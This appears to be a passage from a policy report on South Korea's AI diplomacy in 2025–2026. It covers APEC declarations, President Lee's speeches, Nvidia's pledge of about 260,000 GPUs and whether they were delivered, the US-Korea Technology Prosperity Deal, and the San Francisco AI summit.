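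The main declaration, the Shenzhen Outlook, comes somewhat closer. In the English text from APEC (2026), the leaders encouraged members to address "potential risks" such as data breaches, online scams and the deliberate misuse of "digital and emerging technologies". The same sentence in the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), explicitly mentions AI, so only English readers have to infer the warning about its misuse. In both versions, the danger comes from people with bad intentions, as it mostly had in Lee's UN speech, and the leaders did not mention AI systems that escape human control.

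Even so, the sentence weakens both explanations for the leaders' silence at Gyeongju. A year later, the same economic forum agreed to a reference to risk, with both the United States and China taking part. APEC's remit and consensus rule make strong language on AI safety unlikely, but the leaders could still have mentioned misuse in 2025.

The leaders at Shenzhen said little about the Initiative itself. They commended it as one of APEC's efforts to "advance discussions" on digital and emerging technologies, but did not name any results, although the program was supposed to produce training, policy reviews and investment. Eduardo Pedrosa, who heads the APEC Secretariat, had been warmer at the Chengdu forum, calling the Initiative "a practical framework to share expertise", according to APEC.

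Washington and Beijing disagreed as openly as before. Trump attended this time and vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to Castillo and Kurtenbach's *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

### Lee's return and the Asia-Pacific AI Center

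Lee told business leaders in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026 that the Initiative had been a shared promise and that the priority now was to put it into practice. In the speech, reported in iNews24's *높아지는 무역 장벽 속…AI혁신 확장·공급망 더 협력해야* (2026), he also sharpened his argument about inequality, saying that AI could deepen the division of the world economy if only the leading countries and companies cooperated on it. He wanted companies in developing countries to be able to use it to raise their productivity too.

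The next day he told the other leaders that AI brought "new risks and uncertainties", iNews24 reports. He had proposed common norms as the answer to the dangers of AI in New York, but in Shenzhen his answer was an AI basic society, which he called the new standard for a new era. *President pitches AI, energy security, inclusive growth to APEC* (Lee Dasom, 2026), an article on the Korean government's website, translated the phrase as an "AI-based society", which loses the reference to welfare and basic rights.

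Korea's most concrete promise at Gyeongju was the Asia-Pacific AI Center, a Korean project rather than an APEC institution. In the Initiative, the leaders only "acknowledge" Korea's decision to set it up, and they specify that Korea will pay for it and run it independently. They acknowledge "similar initiatives and efforts of other economies" in the same sentence, so the center has no special status. Korea did not have to negotiate a budget with 20 other members, but the center depends entirely on Korean money and political will.

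More than a year later, Korea was still setting up the center. Lee told the Shenzhen meeting that the center, "now being established", would be a hub for regional cooperation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Lee outlines Korea's role in APEC cooperation on AI, energy, inclusive growth* (2026). In the Korean wording quoted by iNews24, he said a little more tentatively that Korea is working toward establishing it. He also offered to share what Korea had learned from developing advanced models with private companies, expanding its computing infrastructure and using AI in manufacturing.

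## What did Nvidia promise Korea, and what has come of it?

Nvidia promised to sell more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and four major companies, at prices it did not disclose. Parts of the plan rested on memoranda of understanding, which are usually not binding. In November 2026 Korea's science minister said the plan still stood but did not say how many chips had arrived. By then Korean companies had announced far larger sales of their own chips to Nvidia and other American firms.

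### The meeting in Gyeongju

Lee met Jensen Huang, Nvidia's founder and then its chief executive, at the APEC venue on 31 October 2025. The heads of Samsung Electronics, SK, Hyundai Motor and the internet company Naver joined them. Lee said Korea aimed to become the "AI capital" of the Asia-Pacific region and asked Nvidia to help build an "AI ecosystem" there, according to Asia Business Daily's *Physical AI Collaboration with Samsung, SK, Hyundai Motor, and Naver* (2025). He also offered the country as a "testbed" that would "never fail but achieve great success", as quoted in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Meets with Jensen Huang, Creates Friendly Atmosphere with "Chimaek" Gathering Mention*.

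Lee came closest to discussing governance when he said that if Nvidia was responsible for the speed of AI innovation, Korea was the best partner to "set the right direction". He did not say what that direction was. The published excerpts include nothing from him on risk, safety or rules, though he may have said more.

Nvidia would be an obvious company to ask for the verification hardware that Bengio had urged governments to invest in five weeks before the supply deal, though such a deal is an unlikely occasion for a warning about AI.

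### Who the GPUs are for

The allocation comes from Nvidia's (2025) announcement. The company calls several of the planned data centers "AI factories", its term for those built to train and run AI models.

| Buyer | GPUs (approximate) | Planned use |
|---|---|---|
| Korean government | 50,000 | Computing power for research institutes, startups and AI companies, including those developing Korean language models |
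| Samsung Electronics | 50,000 | Designing and manufacturing chips; developing home robots |
| SK Group | 50,000 | Chip research and production; cloud services for manufacturers, startups and public agencies |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 | Self-driving cars, automated factories and robots |
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 | AI models for industries such as shipbuilding, and services for the public |

Much of this is for what Nvidia calls physical AI, which operates machines such as cars and robots. Samsung and SK also planned to build digital twins of their chip plants, detailed virtual copies in which engineers can test a change before making it on the real production line.

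Nvidia's figures are inexact. Its announcement promised the government "over 50,000" GPUs at the top and "up to 50,000" further down. It said SK's site "can host" over 50,000, while Martin's post on Nvidia's blog, *Korea Joins AI Industrial Revolution*, put the site's capacity at up to 60,000. The figures are for how large the data centers could become, and a company can build such a site without filling it.

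Even so, Nvidia promised Korea more chips than it had pledged to the United Kingdom and Germany combined. It had pledged 120,000 chips of the same generation, called Blackwell, to the United Kingdom and 100,000 to Germany, according to The Korea Daily's *Nvidia bets big on Korea’s AI future with 260,000 Blackwell processors*. If Nvidia delivers all of the Korean government's share, that alone would fulfill Lee's campaign pledge of at least 50,000 processors.

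### What kind of commitment it was

Bloomberg's *Nvidia Forges AI Deals With South Korea’s Biggest Companies* (2025) reported that Nvidia had not disclosed the financial terms, and The Korea Daily reported that there was no public timeline. Nvidia said only that the government's share would grow "over the next several years" from a first installment of 13,000 GPUs. Its announcement ends with a notice that its forward-looking statements are "not guarantees of future performance". The notice means that the announcement is not itself a contract, but American companies routinely add one, so it is no sign that Nvidia doubted the plan.

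At least two parts of the plan were based on memoranda. According to Jo (2025), *Korea secures 260,000 Nvidia GPUs for AI push*, Naver Cloud signed one with Nvidia on AI for industry, and Hyundai signed another with Nvidia and the science ministry. The Hyundai project came with an investment of about $3 billion. Most accounts describe this as a joint investment by Hyundai and Nvidia, but how much each would contribute was not public.

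Asia Business Daily's *[Gyeongju APEC] Jensen Huang* (2025) estimated that the 260,000 GPUs were worth 14 trillion won (about $10 billion), or about 54 million won per GPU and 2.7 trillion won for each share of 50,000. The Korea Daily reported that the $3 billion for Hyundai's project included the value of its GPUs. If both reports are right, more than 60 percent of that investment would be spent on Nvidia's products.

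Korea had good reason to celebrate a large purchase. With chips so scarce, a promise of supply was valuable even at full price.

### The agreement with Washington

Two days before the Nvidia announcement, the United States and South Korea signed a memorandum of understanding called the Technology Prosperity Deal (Office of the Federal Register, *Joint Statement on a Memorandum of Understanding*, 2025). Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council in September, signed for the United States, and science minister Bae Kyung-hoon signed for Korea.

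The two governments agreed to cooperate on "promoting the export of trusted AI technology stacks", according to a report carried by New Kerala. A stack is the set of products an AI service needs, from chips and data centers to models and applications. The consultancy BowerGroupAsia, in *Trump Embraces Japan and Korea AI Tech Stacks and Investment Commitments*, called such exports the Trump administration's core objective in this deal and a similar one with Japan. The administration wanted its allies to build their AI on American technology. Korea would be doing so with 260,000 Nvidia GPUs, although the White House did not mention Nvidia in its summary of the deal.

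The agreement also shifted the focus of the partnership between the two countries' AI safety bodies to "metrology and standards innovation", according to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025). Metrology is the science of measurement, and better ways to measure what AI systems do would help with safety. But the summary does not mention severe risks.

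Washington also wanted Korea to reduce burdens on technology companies and remove barriers to "innovative data hosting architectures". These changes would probably help American cloud companies compete in Korea, where Lee was trying to build computing capacity under national control.

### What had arrived by late 2026

*Samsung shaken by 'Jensen Huang shock'* (Lee Gwang-young, 2026) reports that Huang had resigned by mid-November 2026 after 33 years in charge of Nvidia, unsettling stock markets. On 13 November Bae wrote on Facebook that business cooperation would continue and that his ministry had met Nvidia to discuss pending issues. Nvidia had originally announced "over 260,000" GPUs, but *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (The Korea Times, 2026) describes the commitment as "up to 260,000", which may only be loose wording. The article gives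 no figure for GPUs delivered, either in total or to any buyer.

Nvidia's earnings call in August 2026 offered more detail on the companies, but no delivery figures. 권 (2026), in *엔비디아 컨콜서 삼성·SK·LG·현대차 언급…韓 기업 존재감 커져*, reported on each of them:

- **Hyundai** was building its AI infrastructure around the 50,000 Blackwell GPUs.
- **SK Telecom**, part of SK Group, was building an AI cloud in Korea with a capacity on the scale of a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.
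- **Naver** planned to expand its own AI infrastructure to a similar scale.
- **Samsung** was using Nvidia software in chip production. The software speeds up the calculations for printing circuit patterns on silicon by as much as 20 times.

These reports show that the projects were active, but not how many of the promised GPUs were running. Samsung's use of Nvidia software is weak evidence of progress on its AI factory. Another SK project, a data center in Ulsan with Amazon's cloud division, was to receive some of the GPUs and had a target date of 2027 from the start.

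Less is known about the government's share. Nvidia's 2025 announcement mentioned the first 13,000 GPUs and a National AI Computing Center that Korea had not yet established. Neither Bae's statement, as The Korea Times reported it, nor 권's account of the earnings call mentions any progress on the center or gives the number of GPUs the government has bought.

Delay matters because the chips quickly become outdated. Nvidia has since released Blackwell's successor, Vera Rubin, which can produce ten times as much AI output from the same amount of electricity, according to Nvidia figures cited in *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). By December 2026 Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 racks of it a month, or about 72,000 GPUs. At that rate, it takes Nvidia less than four months to ship as many GPUs as it promised Korea. Buyers who receive Blackwell chips late will therefore get less of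 an advantage from them than Lee could expect in 2025. The government may avoid this problem, since Nvidia promised it "the latest" GPUs and did not limit later installments to Blackwell.

### Electricity, dependence and who benefits

The 260,000 GPUs would need about 650 megawatts of power, roughly two-thirds of a large nuclear reactor's output. This estimate is based on the data centers that Korean and American companies agreed to pursue in July 2026, which would have 2 million GPUs and a capacity of 5 gigawatts, according to The Korea Times' *Korean, global tech firms agree on $950 bil. cooperation projects* (2026). That is 2.5 kilowatts for each GPU and the equipment around it.

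Korea can probably manage that much if the sites are spread across the country, but the larger plans are harder. The Korea Times editorial *Korea's ambitious AI vision* (2026) urged the government to build electricity, water and transmission systems faster for the three "megaprojects" it had recently announced in chips, data centers and physical AI. Lee has acknowledged the problem, and in San Francisco he listed a stable energy supply among the things that now decide which countries can compete in AI. More efficient chips will help, though companies may respond by running more of them.

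Another objection is that the 2025 plan made Korea more dependent on one American supplier, even though Huang called it "a perfect example of sovereign AI". In August 2026 Seoul Shinmun's *국내 기업 6곳 ‘엔비디아 동맹’… AI두뇌 얻고 종속 관계 시험대* (2026) reported concern about this after six Korean companies expanded their work with Nvidia. The dependence includes software, because programmers write much of the world's AI code for Nvidia's CUDA platform, and moving that code to another company's chips takes time and money. Experts told the newspaper that Korea should develop its own chips and software to gain bargaining power.

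In September 2026 the government said it would run AI tools for civil servants on Korean neural processing units (NPUs), the type of specialized AI chip that FuriosaAI designs. Officials would compare the chips' performance and cost with those of GPUs, according to 한 (2026), in *[AI 고속도로] 공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도*. This is a sensible test, but running a finished model on a different chip is usually simpler than training a large new one on it. Korea's sovereign model project was to use Nvidia's training software and datasets as well as its GPUs.

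Whether the plan counts as sovereign AI depends on what Korea wants to control. With the GPUs in Korea, the government can decide who uses them and which languages and data its models learn from, and no foreign cloud company can raise the price of using them. But Korea cannot make replacements, so it will have to keep buying them from abroad, and the US government could restrict future sales.

It is also unclear whether the allocation fits Lee's slogan, "AI for all". Companies are to receive 210,000 of the GPUs, about four-fifths, and 150,000 of those go to Samsung, SK and Hyundai, three of Korea's biggest conglomerates. These three are likely to use their chips first to improve their own products and factories.

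SK's chairman, Chey Tae-won, addressed part of this concern at the meeting with Lee, when he said that the public sector and startups would be able to use SK's digital twin platform. According to The Korea Daily, however, SK's cloud for manufacturers and public agencies would need only about 2,000 of the group's 50,000 processors. The government's share addresses the concern better because it is meant for researchers and smaller companies, but Nvidia said that share would take several years to complete.

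None of the announced terms include the public shareholding that Lee had suggested before his election.

### The San Francisco summit

On 24 July 2026 Lee held an AI summit in San Francisco with the heads of the same four Korean groups. Huang attended, as did Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Hock Tan of the American chip company Broadcom. Lee presented his San Francisco Declaration on Artificial Intelligence there, a speech setting out Korea's plans, which no other government signed.

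Lee pledged that Korea would become an "irreplaceable pillar" of the AI supply chain, adopt AI faster than any other country, help other countries develop AI suited to their languages and industries, and make AI more responsible and human-centered. As part of the adoption pledge, he promised to launch an "AI for All" project for all 50 million citizens toward the end of the year.

Kim Yong-beom, Lee's chief of staff for policy, valued the business agreements at the summit at $950 billion. Yi (2026) broke down the figure in *$950 bil. chip partnerships reinforce Korea's place in global AI supply chain*. Samsung signed a $200 billion memorandum with Broadcom for memory chips, manufacturing and packaging through 2030. SK signed agreements worth $750 billion to supply chips to Nvidia and others over five years. Those two items add up to $950 billion without the $10 billion of AI factories that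 Naver planned to build around the world. The total is therefore mostly a forecast of what Korean companies will sell, and gives little indication of how much anyone will invest in AI in Korea.

SK Hynix's partnership with Nvidia, which covers high-bandwidth memory and cooperation on data centers, accounts for more than $500 billion of SK's share. SK Hynix was already Nvidia's main supplier of this memory in 2025, but not on this scale. The partnership's stated value is about 50 times the estimated price of the 260,000 GPUs.

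It is less certain how much of this Nvidia has ordered. 권 writes that the company reported in August that its purchase commitments to all suppliers had risen in one quarter from $119 billion to $279 billion, mainly because of memory. The increase is strong evidence of demand. But the new total was little more than half the stated value of the SK Hynix partnership alone, so Nvidia had probably not yet placed firm orders for much of that partnership. The Korea Times' editorial also noted calls for more specific figures behind the summit's memoranda.

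These sales are the best answer to the worry about dependence, because Nvidia cannot build its leading processors without high-bandwidth memory. Samsung and SK Hynix make about 80 percent of the world's supply, according to the same editorial. But the two companies may not use their bargaining power for the government's purposes, and the editorial warned that Chinese memory makers were catching up. Higher memory prices could also hurt Korea, because Nvidia might pass them on to its GPU customers.

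In San Francisco, Lee said much less about the dangers of AI than he had in New York, and he did not use the word "risk" in the declaration. He asked how countries could ensure that developers base AI on "human-centered values" and that everyone shares fairly in its benefits. He answered mainly with plans for sharing the benefits, including his AI basic society. On safety, he offered to share Korea's experience of implementing "safe, trustworthy AI systems" under its AI Basic Act. He did not repeat his call for common global norms.

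He also invited the companies to bring their technologies to Korea, where he said they could become reality "faster than anywhere else". In Gyeongju he had described speed as Nvidia's role and direction as Korea's, but in San Francisco he promised speed from Korea too.

In his closing remarks, Lee compared AI to a "new fire" that humanity had discovered, according to *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약"* (송, 2026). Fire, like the knife in his UN speech, can do harm as well as good, but this time he spoke only of the need to respond to something unavoidable and of how capably Korea had done so.

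The visit produced some safety news from one of the companies, Anthropic. Amodei said it had signed memoranda with Korea's science ministry and would run AI security and cybersecurity tests under them, according to Financial News (2026).
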